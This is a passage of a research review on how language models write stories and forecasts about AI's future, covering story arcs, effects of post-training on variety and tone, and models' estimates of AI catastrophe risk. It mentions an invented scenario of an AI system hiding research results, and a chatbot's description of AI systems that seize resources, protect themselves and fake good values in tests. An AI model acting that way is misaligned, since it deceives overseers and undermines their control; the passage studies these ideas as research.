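The average tie between characters scored −0.061 in human stories and between 0.235 and 0.659 in machine stories, with GPT-4o the highest. About 47% of the ties in the average human story were positive, compared with 83% in the average GPT-4o story. The friendly characters in machine stories also formed tight groups that kept appearing together, while in human stories the hostile ties were more tightly connected.

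A passage's tone is an imperfect sign of how its characters relate, however. Two friends hiding from a killer robot appear in a frightening passage, so the method could record them as enemies. Nonaka and Perry also had the models plan characters and plots from a fixed template, which may have made the stories more alike. The result still fits other findings. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) reports nostalgia, national clichés and little desire for conquest in stories by GPT-4o mini, though it leaves open whether the prompt made the stories similar.

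Tension differs from conflict, since even a war story can be predictable. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared tension in synopses of recent films and in synopses that GPT-4 wrote from the same genres and opening situations, with names and titles altered. Trained readers marked five turning points in each synopsis. The first three came at similar places in both sets, but GPT-4 reached the major setback and the climax earlier than human writers. Its stories were also less emotionally intense, and the gap grew from the midpoint onwards. To measure intensity, the researchers had GPT-4 choose three adjectives for the main character's feelings in every sentence, then looked up each adjective in a dictionary of emotional scores.

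A newer method, used in *Spoiler Alert* (2026), measures tension by how hard a story is to predict. A model writes many possible endings for a story, and a judge model decides whether each one resembles the real continuation. The fewer that do, the higher the story scores for tension. Four out of five expert readers put the high-, medium- and low-tension stories in the same order as the measure did, although they rated only six stories. On individual endings, the judge agreed with the majority of human readers 68.3% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other.

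### How often machine stories end well

Tian and colleagues also give the clearest count of endings. They sorted stories into seven types according to how the main character's fortune rises and falls. In "Man in a Hole", for example, the character starts well, falls into a crisis and recovers. In "Riches to Rags", the character's fortune declines from start to finish, and in "Oedipus" it falls, rises and falls again. Three readers labelled each of 440 synopses.

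Two unhappy arcs, "Riches to Rags" and "Oedipus", made up nearly 24% of the human synopses but only 3% of GPT-4's. "Riches to Rags" accounted for 14.6% of the human synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's, and "Oedipus" for 9.3% and 1.7%. These totals omit "Icarus", which also ends in a fall, so they understate the share of unhappy endings in at least one of the groups. "Rags to Riches", a steady rise, accounted for 4.4% of the human synopses and 13.0% of GPT-4's. More than half of GPT-4's stories were "Man in a Hole", which was also the most common arc among human writers. Tian and colleagues suggest tuning as a possible cause, but testing that would require a comparison with a base model.

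These were film plots of every kind, each about 700 words long, written by a 2023 version of GPT-4. Stories about AI might end worse, since so much existing fiction about AI does, and newer chat models may write different endings. *StoryScope* covers newer models, but it measures how a plot resolves rather than whether it ends happily. For example, a story whose heroine comes to accept that machines run the world counts as resolved through acceptance. A resolution through reconciliation need not be happy either, and Russell and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 tends to leave reconciliation partial or ambiguous.

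The evidence that models write hopeful endings is therefore strongest for older models. For newer models, it supports only the claim that their endings are tidier than those of human authors and more often depend on what the hero does or realizes.

### Coding one story about AI

One of GPT-4's stories in *Experimental Narratives* is a good test of these measures. Dr. Elara Morgan builds an AI called Aria and falls in love with her. Mr. Grayson wants the technology for his organisation, and when Elara refuses, he threatens to expose the romance. Elara and Aria discover that the organisation plans to create an army of AI humanoids without free will. They defeat the organisation, the public hails Elara as a hero, and Aria becomes a symbol of hope.

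A reader codes the arc by following Elara's fortunes. If her life as a brilliant inventor counts as a high start, the story falls and then rises, an arc called "Man in a Hole". It is a "Cinderella" story, which rises, falls and rises again, if her long days and nights alone in the laboratory count as a low start. Two careful readers could disagree on the label and still agree that the story ends well.

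Most of the *StoryScope* questions are easy to answer for this story. Elara's choices resolve the plot, there are no subplots, and the narrator explains the moral. But the couple bring down an organisation, so the resolution comes through action rather than the inward resolution that distinguishes machine fiction.

Under the network method, Elara and Aria would have a positive tie, and each would probably have a negative tie with Grayson. The average would be (1 − 1 − 1) / 3, or about −0.33. That would make this story more hostile than the average human story in Nonaka and Perry's collection, even though it is a romance with a triumphant ending. Nonaka and Perry would have excluded it because they required at least ten characters, but the calculation shows why friendly ties and happy endings need to be counted separately.

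These codes don't record how the story portrays AI. To study that, a researcher needs to ask further questions, such as what role the AI character plays, where the danger comes from and what happens to humanity. In this story, Aria is a helper, the danger comes from people who want to misuse AI, and humanity escapes. But someone counting "stories in which AI is a threat" could reasonably include it because of the planned army. Unless the researcher decides what counts as a threat before reading, the same stories could yield quite different percentages.

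### From an ending to a forecast

A model's happy endings don't necessarily show that it expects AI to go well, partly because a story arc follows a character rather than the world. If machines take over in chapter one but the heroine eventually finds her lost daughter, readers would code the ending as happy even though the catastrophe still happened. In *StoryScope*, Gemini 3 Flash had both the tidiest endings of the five models and the bleakest settings, with 88% of its stories labelled bleak and oppressive. Whether its fiction counts as optimistic depends on whether a researcher measures endings or settings.

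Endings also change easily with the request. When Tian and colleagues built story arcs into their prompts, the stories were 45% more diverse than with plain prompting. A model that has just written a comedy can write a tragedy on request, and there is no reason to think that its estimate of any real risk has changed.

A count of endings also depends on the kind of story the model is writing, as in the earlier example of a hundred histories of AI. Few people would use the share of films that end unhappily to estimate the share of lives that do. A better test would be to get many stories and many probability estimates about the same event from each model, then check whether the event happens in more of the stories when the estimates are higher. None of these studies collected probability estimates.

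## Base models and chat models as writers

Tian and colleagues suspected that tuning made GPT-4's endings happier, but a comparison with human stories can't test that, because people and GPT-4 differ in far more than tuning. In a cleaner test, researchers give the same opening to a base model and to the chat model built from it, then compare many continuations from each. Both models learned from the same pretraining text, so any systematic difference comes from post-training or from how the researchers prompted them.

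Comparing a base model with its chat version requires access to the base model, so most studies use open models. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is especially useful because the institute publishes a version from each stage of post-training. The comparisons below measured fiction and poetry in general, and none had the two versions write about the future of AI.

### Less conflict, but not less fear

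The most detailed comparison comes from Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*. They took 3,353 human short stories, most of them from *The New Yorker*, and cut each one off at four points between 40% and 90% of the way through. Four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model then wrote five continuations from each cut. One was the base model, and the others came from successive stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers where one is marked as better; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check.

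A classifier labelled the main emotion in each sentence. For the *New Yorker* stories, it gave these shares of sentences:

| Main emotion | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Threat or anxiety | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Sadness or loss | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
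| Warmth | 6.4% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |

"Conflict" here means anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. The fully tuned model wrote much less of it than the human authors, but slightly more fear and sadness and slightly less warmth. If this pattern carried over to stories about AI, a chat model might describe a dangerous machine calmly, with characters who worry but seldom lose their tempers.

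The base model's 46.7% should be treated with some caution. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 500 words but only 12 sentences, or roughly 40 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors. Much of that text was probably rambling, and the classifier may have handled it badly. The results are more consistent in the two smaller collections, one from writing workshops and one from a self-publishing website. In both, the base model's share of conflict was close to the human level (12.2% against 11.2%, and 9.7% against 9.9%), and post-training roughly halved it. A halving is therefore a more believable estimate of post-training's effect than a fall from 47% to 8%.

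The prompts also differed, as the base model received only the story so far, while the tuned versions were also instructed to continue it to its conclusion. To check whether this mattered, Li and colleagues added the instruction before the base model's text. For the *New Yorker* stories, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 79.0% to 68.9%, still far above the fully tuned model's 20.7%. They also compared base and tuned versions of three other models, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, on all three collections. The combined share was lower in the tuned version in all nine cases, but sometimes only slightly, as with Llama's drop from 57.2% to 55.8% on the website stories.

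One of the website stories comes close to the subject of AI. Two non-human beings that live in the atmosphere debate whether rescuing humanity would also help them survive. In the human version, one of them says, "First we save an intelligent species from extinction." The fully tuned model wrote, "We save ourselves, and them." Li and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. They did not code how any of the stories ended, so they did not measure whether tuning makes a model less likely to write an unhappy ending. The continuations would be poorly suited to measuring this anyway, because the base model had no instruction to reach an ending.

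### Less variety

Researchers had already reported the loss of variety by 2023, when *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cited several studies in which reinforcement learning narrowed a model's outputs, an effect known as mode collapse. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) reported that the effect persisted in GPT-3 and Llama 2 models despite a penalty meant to keep them close to their starting point. Mode collapse is hard to notice in a single text. *Echoes in AI* (2025) collected 100 GPT-4 continuations of a very short story by Franz Kafka and found that the same plot elements kept recurring, although any one of them could have seemed original on its own.

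Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the loss in five pairs of small base and tuned models. They used 53 story ideas from a Reddit writing forum and generated 50 stories per idea from each model. One of their measures, the Vendi score, estimates how many effectively different stories a set contains:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the stories, divided by the number of stories. Fifty identical stories score 1, 25 copies each of two unrelated stories score 2, and fifty stories with nothing in common score 50. In all five pairs, the tuned model's stories were less varied than the base model's on every measure. In the two OLMo models that Peeperkorn and colleagues followed stage by stage, DPO reduced variety the most and RLVR had little effect.

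Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in writing style. Across five continuations of the same opening, the fully tuned model's style had 0.43 times the variance of the base model's, and most of the drop occurred during DPO.

If a chat model writes a hundred histories of the 2030s, they may be versions of the same few stories. This is another reason not to treat how often an ending appears as the probability that it will happen.

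Tuning does not have to make stories less varied. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) trained models on example answers with added tags that mark where creative writing starts and ends. Stories became more varied in most of the model families tested, generally with no loss of quality. Peeperkorn and colleagues recovered some variety without retraining by averaging the base and tuned models' predictions at each token, though this did not help Llama 3.1 on most measures.

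### Why tuning might change an ending

A simple explanation is that the people who rate answers like pleasant text. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had people compare four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two tuned versions of it. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but the most pleasant one on none. Readers' overall preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The test was small, with 15 poems per topic, and people who prefer pleasant poems about everyday subjects may still want thrillers to end badly.

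Even a mild preference among raters could have a large effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when raters disagree, preference training greatly over-represents the majority. With only two possible endings, the standard method in its ideal form gives:

odds after tuning = odds before tuning × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is the share of raters who prefer the first ending, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a base model ends half its AI stories in recovery and half in disaster, and 60% of raters prefer recovery. With β = 1, the tuned model writes recovery 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of recovery become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model writes recovery 98% of the time even though 40% of raters preferred disaster.

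Another possibility is that the model copies the balanced format of its example answers, and it might not need many examples. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories by asking four chat models for a story with no further instructions. Just over half included a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, such as "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker". These words are rare in novels and in OLMo's pretraining text. They are more common in the stories used for OLMo's post-training, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contain any of them.

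Copying alone can't explain how often lighthouses appear in the generated stories, though. The name "Elias" occurs about 53 times per million words in OLMo's post-training stories and 2,428 times per million in the generated ones. Something in training amplified a small group of stories. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that the models learned to avoid the adult content and copyrighted characters found in many of the other post-training stories, which left the harmless lighthouse stories to imitate. They did not test this or collect stories from base models. If they are right, a chat model could pick up a standard AI future in the same way, from a few inoffensive examples.

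The assistant persona may also affect the narrator. An assistant trained to be careful and fair might tell a story carefully and fairly, even when the narrator is supposed to be a frightened engineer. The coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues, in which a tuned Claude model favoured one outcome while writing the user's words, suggests that the persona can influence text written in another voice. A more direct clue comes from Peeperkorn and colleagues, who prompted each tuned model both in its chat format and with plain text to continue. The chat format gave less varied stories on nearly every measure, so the format itself had some effect. But the tuned models were less varied than their base models even with plain text, so the format can't be the whole cause. The experiment also measured variety, not the narrator's tone.

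The last explanation is that tuning may push a model towards whatever ending was already most typical, without any preference for happy endings. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to favour answers to which a base model already gives high probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the cause is the training objective, because a model trained to maximise its average reward will naturally settle on few outputs. Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In pretraining, the loss is high when a model gives low probability to something people write, whereas in preference training it is high when the model writes something people would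 not approve of, and leaving out a rare but good ending adds little to it.

This kind of amplification is clear when models pick random numbers. West and Potts asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The Llama base models chose 7 slightly more often than other numbers, and the tuned versions chose it far more often. Adjusting the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, did not remove the problem.

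### Telling the explanations apart

Stories about AI would be a good way to test whether tuning changes a model's writing mainly through raters' liking for pleasant text or mainly by amplifying typical endings, since the two explanations predict opposite results. Suppose 70 of 100 base-model continuations of an AI thriller end in catastrophe. The tuned model should produce fewer than 70 such endings if raters' liking for pleasant text is the main influence, and more if tuning mostly amplifies the typical ending. General fiction would be a weaker test, since its typical ending is often happy.

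The example answers should take effect during SFT, before any preference training. Researchers could test this by retraining a model with the balanced essays on AI removed, or with bleak ones added. The persona's influence should weaken when the same tuned model continues a plain document with no chat markers. To test raters' preferences directly, researchers could show people two equally well-written endings to the same story about AI, then train one copy of the model on their choices and another on the opposite choices.

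The results so far do not point to a single cause. Li and colleagues found that conflict in their *New Yorker* stories fell most between the base model and SFT, while surprise fell most at DPO. They mention possible causes, including raters' taste and the style of the example answers, but say that separating them would require controlled changes to the training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that training on example answers can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. A result from one model may not hold for another.

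### Three openings for one future

Base models are awkward to test because they continue documents. When Peeperkorn and colleagues gave base models only a story idea, the models often produced repetitive text or something that wasn't a story. The researchers had to add the first 20 tokens of a human-written story to keep the models writing the story. Those tokens also give the model information about what kind of document it is continuing.

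Take one invented event. In 2031, a company discovers that the AI system running its research has been hiding results. A researcher could open the document in any of these ways:

- **A novel:** "The night shift had gone home before Ines noticed that the machine had stopped reporting its failures."
- **A forum post:** "Unpopular opinion, but people are reading far too much into the hidden results."
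- **A think-tank report:** "Executive summary. This report examines the 2031 disclosure failure and makes six recommendations."

Things will probably get worse for Ines in the novel, since a thriller that opens with a secret has to develop it. The forum post is likely to turn into an argument, perhaps with replies from people who disagree, and may never describe what happened next. The report is meant to give six recommendations, which presupposes that a government will still exist to read them. The novel would probably contain the most catastrophes and the report the fewest.

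A chat model may be less sensitive to the opening. In the human stories that Li and colleagues used, the combined share of conflict and surprise differed by 17.8 percentage points between the highest and lowest of the three collections, but in the fully tuned model's continuations it differed by only 3.3 points. If the same happened with AI futures, the apparent effect of tuning would depend on the opening. A researcher who used only the novel might find that tuning had made the model much more hopeful, while one who used only the report might find no change.

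The length of the opening also matters. Li and colleagues supplied at least 40% of each story, which sets much of the tone in advance, so they regard their estimates as a lower bound. A fair test on AI futures would give both versions of the model the same openings, with many in each genre, and report the genres separately.

### A base model is not a record of what people think

Even before a company tunes it, a base model is not a reliable guide to people's real expectations about AI, because pretraining text records what people published rather than what they expected. A base model can also imitate human writing inaccurately. The OLMo base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the *New Yorker* authors whose stories it was continuing. Li and colleagues suggest that emotional genres are over-represented in web text, though the rambling sentences may be partly responsible.

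Recent base models have also been trained on text from earlier language models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, as the last one trained without such text. A base model released in 2026 may therefore have learned some of its ways of portraying AI's future from chat models, including their habits of balance and reassurance. The gap between base and chat versions could then shrink from one generation to the next, even if the developer's tuning stayed the same.

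## Asking models how likely an AI catastrophe is

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely an AI catastrophe is. Unlike most studies of machine fiction, this one measured what models write about AI's future, but it collected numbers and short explanations rather than scenarios. A model's stories don't provide such estimates. The estimates are outputs and don't prove that a model holds a belief about the risk.

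The question comes word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the research organisation AI Impacts reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents give the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline, and a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over their lives could count.

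Each model had to give a probability, a range it was 90% confident contained the right figure, the most likely cause from a list of four, and an explanation of up to 150 words. Kauk sent the prompt on 6 November 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models. The models had no web access and no standing instructions. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from no reasoning to the maximum. The 3,330 requests cost about $35, and 96.7% produced a valid answer. Apart from technical failures, only 40 replies were unusable, so outright refusals must have been rare.

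### A narrow range around 10%

The models' estimates were much closer together than the researchers' answers to the same question:

| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because each researcher answered once, while each model's figure is an average of at least five answers, which removes some of the random variation between runs. Kauk reports a reliability of 0.54 for a single answer, meaning that nearly half the variation between single answers was due to chance differences between runs. At that reliability, the standard deviation would be about 5.8 points if each model had answered once, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

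Researchers' estimates vary partly because they disagree about what AI is. Field found that experts cluster around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Individual estimates run from effectively zero, for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The models learned from text by people in both camps, but hardly any of them gave an answer typical of either extreme. According to Kauk, the models' position plausibly reflects both an average of what people have written and the effects of later training. This fits the loss of variety that post-training causes in fiction, though Kauk did not test base models.

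The human figures also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% for a slightly differently worded question, among people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard University and answered before it began. The models' estimates are lower than that mean but higher than the median researcher's estimate.

### What goes with a higher estimate

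Kauk used a regression to estimate how the answers varied with price, release date, developer region and reasoning setting, while holding the other factors constant. The results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Models from Chinese developers had an odds ratio of 1.25 compared with US models. For a US model that puts the risk at 10%, the conversion is:

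odds for the US model = 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111

odds for a similar Chinese model = 0.111 × 1.25 = 0.139

probability = 0.139 / 1.139 = 12.2%

The difference is therefore about two percentage points, not 25. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.03 to 1.52, corresponds to a range of 10.3% to 14.4%. Even this small difference is uncertain. When Kauk tested all three regional groups together (the US, China and everywhere else), the P value was 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The regional difference was clearer in the upper ends of the models' ranges, where the joint test gave P = 0.005.

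Price was more clearly associated with the estimate. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Expensive models are usually more capable, so Kauk treats price as a rough stand-in for capability. Capable models may give higher estimates because they assess the danger better, or because they retain more of what experts have published, including surveys whose means are well above their medians. Kauk has released the models' explanations, so other researchers could check whether expensive models mention surveys more often.

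Newer models did not give clearly higher or lower estimates than older ones, but their estimates varied less from one model to the next. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for those released on or after that date. The newer models' ranges also extended higher.

More reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimate either, but it raised the upper end of the range. Compared with the medium setting, the upper end was 2.7 points higher at maximum and 1.5 points lower with reasoning switched off. If the models were working out the risk step by step, extra reasoning might be expected to change their best estimate too. The result fits a simpler explanation, that a model starts with a familiar number and uses reasoning to add doubt around it. But these are averages, and they could hide models whose estimates moved in opposite directions.

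### Why most answers named loss of control

Asked for the primary cause if the catastrophe occurred, models at their default settings chose "rogue AI", meaning loss of control over AI, in 88% of answers. A competitive race between companies or countries accounted for 10%, organisational failures for 1%, and malicious use for less than 0.5%. Of the 241 models, 221 chose rogue AI in most of their runs.

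This result resembles the story told in the AI-risk canon, and the prompt supplied much of that story. Its description of rogue AI mentions systems that seek power and systems that only appear to be under control, so a model could choose that option without recalling the canon's argument. The list of causes can't fully explain the result, however, because the other three causes also came with descriptions and examples, and Kauk shuffled the order for every request.

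Asking about the extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity probably also led more models to name loss of control. A terrorist who used AI to kill a million people would cause neither outcome, and "disempowerment" suggests that something else has taken power. The models also had to choose one cause, even though one cause can lead to another. If two companies race to release a system that neither can control, a model could reasonably name either the race or the rogue system. The 88% is a share of answers, so it does not mean that the models attribute 88% of the risk to loss of control.

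In September 2026, Business Insider ran a less controlled test, giving ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok one prompt without a list of causes. According to Sofokleous10's *How could Artificial Intelligence wipe out humanity?* (2026), Gemini ranked loss of control as the most likely catastrophe, and described systems that gather resources, protect themselves and fake good values during tests. ChatGPT and Gemini both ranked the film scenario, in which a conscious machine turns on people, as the least likely. All four responses also included the claim that many experts consider human misuse a more immediate threat. Human misuse was almost absent from the causes chosen in Kauk's study. The two results are compatible because the most immediate threat need not be the most likely to cause extinction.

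That test can't show what the chatbots would have chosen without guidance, though. Newsbeast's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude και Grok απαντούν σε ερωτήσεις* reports that the prompt asked for the most frequently mentioned scenarios and a ranking based on expert analysis, so a chatbot that repeated the standard AI-risk scenarios was following instructions.

Human experts spread their concerns more widely in a survey that gave them more options. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts who each named their top three concerns from 24 categories. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with only 26.8%. But the survey defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, occurring by 2030. A longer list and a lower threshold would make anyone's answers more varied. Testing whether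 88% is unusually high would require giving researchers the same four options for the same outcome, and Kauk reports no such comparison.

### Are the models repeating published numbers?

Kauk considers it unlikely that the models reached 10% by independent judgment. One piece of evidence is that 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, polls, researchers, experts, scholars or forecasters. That figure comes from a keyword search, which would count "Researchers have not solved this problem", though it cites no estimate, and miss "published figures vary widely". A model can also draw on a survey without mentioning it, so 18% is not the share of answers that copied a number.

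Models could have learned such numbers from many sources. Kauk points out that the survey question and its published answers may have been in their training text. Headlines in January 2024 repeated the survey's 5% median, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that Wikipedia lists experts' estimates, including 50% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites figures of about 10% to 25% from the heads of AI companies, and reports that AI accounts for about 10 percentage points of the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of extinction risk.

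The models answered 10%, so they were not reciting the best-known survey result, which is a median of 5%. Their answer is between that survey's median and its mean, and close to several of the other published figures. Because 10% is a round number, agreement on it is less surprising than agreement on 11.3% would be.

Recent news does not explain the 10% well. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a newer AI Impacts survey in which the median answer to the same question was 10% and the mean 18.3%. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. About half of Kauk's models had come out by early March 2026, so their training text could not have included the published results or the warnings that made headlines in September. One such warning was Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of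 above 10%, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

The evidence that models repeat the AI-risk canon is stronger for the cause of catastrophe in their answers than for the probability. Loss of control is the canon's central claim, but people who take that danger seriously give very different probabilities, from Ord's roughly 10% to Yampolskiy's 99%, so the canon alone would not lead a model to 10%. A figure that low more likely comes from surveys of researchers, many of whom have never come across the canon's main concepts.

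### The same risk in different words

AI Impacts had good reason to ask its question in more than one way. Its researchers received one of three versions at random, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, so any difference in the answers should come from the wording or from chance. The 2023 results were:

| What causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
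| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of an AI system is only one way in which AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe caused by loss of control can't be more probable than one caused by AI advances in general. Yet researchers gave it a higher median and mean probability. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

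For a separate question, researchers assumed that machines would one day outperform people at every task and divided 100% between good and bad long-run outcomes. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, was only 9%, and the median was 5%. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, which the survey paper also cites, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the format of the question. People gave much lower numbers when they first saw the odds of other rare events.

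Kauk used one wording, in English, so the models' agreement on 10% doesn't show that they would still agree, or still answer 10%, under another prompt. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) notes that changes as small as typos could affect tuned models' survey answers, although the models it discusses are now old.

Giving the models all three versions of the question would be a simple way to test where their answers come from. If their estimates are 5% for the broad question and 10% for the narrow one, the models are reproducing a human inconsistency, and the published survey results would be the most likely source.

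The severity of the outcome affects estimates even more than the wording of the question does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. A headline about AI models' estimates of "AI risk" means little unless it specifies the risk.

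### Liking AI is different from thinking it safe

In an older study, *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025) surveyed seven models about their attitudes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with human-level ability across many fields. The models answered a 39-question survey in English over three sessions between 29 December 2023 and 1 January 2024, using a scale from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). The questions covered excitement about AGI, trust in it, its effects on jobs and medicine, and the likelihood that it would dominate people.

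On a scale where 3 is neutral and higher scores are more positive, the models averaged 3.77, from 3.32 for Google's Bard to 4.12 for GPT-4. Three groups of people averaged 2.97, close to neutral, and every model scored higher than every human group. The models' answers changed little between sessions; the largest change was 16 points out of a possible 195, in a model from the search company Perplexity.

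The human groups had 134, 132 and 71 members, and most came from Serbia. Two groups were recruited through university networks and the third through an international community of futurists, so they don't represent people in general. Developers have also replaced the models several times since the study. Bojić and colleagues suggest that the training text may contain more positive accounts of technology, or that developers' tuning encourages positive answers, but they tested neither explanation.

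Bojić and colleagues' study and Kauk's measured different things, so the contrast between a warm view of AGI in 2023 and a 10% chance of catastrophe in 2026 doesn't show that models have become more pessimistic. Someone can expect AGI to cure diseases and still give it a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster. Many AI researchers hold roughly this view. In the 2023 survey, 68.3% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A model with the same combination of views would appear optimistic in Bojić and colleagues' study and pessimistic in Kauk's.

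### Why agreement is not confirmation

The models' agreement on about 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had each studied the question separately. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, many came from the same developer, and developers use similar post-training methods. If the published estimates are too high or too low, the models' estimates are likely to be wrong in the same way.

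A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large group. If n judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0, the 241 models would count as 241 independent judges. With ρ = 0.1 they would count as fewer than ten, and with ρ = 0.5 as two. These values are hypothetical, and nobody can measure the real correlation without knowing the true risk. Still, adding another hundred models would hardly improve the estimate if they had learned from the same text. The narrow range around 10% shows how similar the models are, but it does not make 10% a more precise estimate of the risk.

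The models' agreement would be stronger evidence if their answers drew on information that the published estimates lack. Kauk raises the possibility that the models are beginning to understand their own capabilities, since language models can to some degree predict which questions they will answer correctly. The higher estimates from expensive models and the closer agreement among newer ones would both fit that idea. Kauk says neither result proves it, because newer models may also share more training text or have had more similar tuning. Even a model that could predict its own abilities perfectly would still have to guess how its successors would differ and whether governments and companies would control them.

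### What withholding the polls would show

Kauk proposes checking whether models' estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training text. In the cleanest version, researchers would train two models in the same way, one on a full collection of text and the other on a copy without the probabilities of AI catastrophe given in surveys and by individual experts. They would then ask both models the same question many times and in several wordings.

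If the model trained without the polls gave 2% or 40%, or its answers varied widely, the published numbers would be the likely source of the 10%. If its answer were still 10%, the polls would not be necessary to produce that figure, but the estimate still wouldn't be independent, because the training text would include the arguments, novels and news reports about AI risk. To separate their influence, researchers would need a third model trained without the polls or these texts.

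The filtering would be difficult because an estimate can be written in words, such as "one in ten", or appear in a podcast transcript or another chatbot's answer that somebody posted online. Researchers also can't run the experiment on finished commercial models, and a small model trained for the purpose might not give sensible probabilities. In an easier variation, researchers would add invented polls to the training text, with a median of 30% for example, and measure how far the model's answer moved towards that figure.

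Kauk also recommends repeating the survey as new models appear, but the repeats would be much less informative. The new models' training text will include the newer researcher survey and the alarm of September 2026, and either could raise the estimate. An unchanged estimate would be just as hard to interpret, because the models will probably also have learned from Kauk's paper, whose title gives the answer.

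## Optimism and hedging in models' forecasts

Nobody knows the true risk of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can say whether the 10% that models gave Kauk is too high or too low. But a model might be biased towards forecasting good or bad outcomes on every subject, which would probably affect what it writes about AI. Researchers can check for this bias without knowing the right answers by comparing a model's answers with each other.

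In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of decisions that differed in one detail. In one pair, a marketing manager sets a budget as a percentage, and the second version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. That number is uninformative, so it should not change the budget. They found evidence of each of the 30 biases they tested for in at least some of the models. A test for optimism needs a different pair of questions, one asking how likely something is to go well and the other how likely it is not to.

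### Separate questions about success and failure

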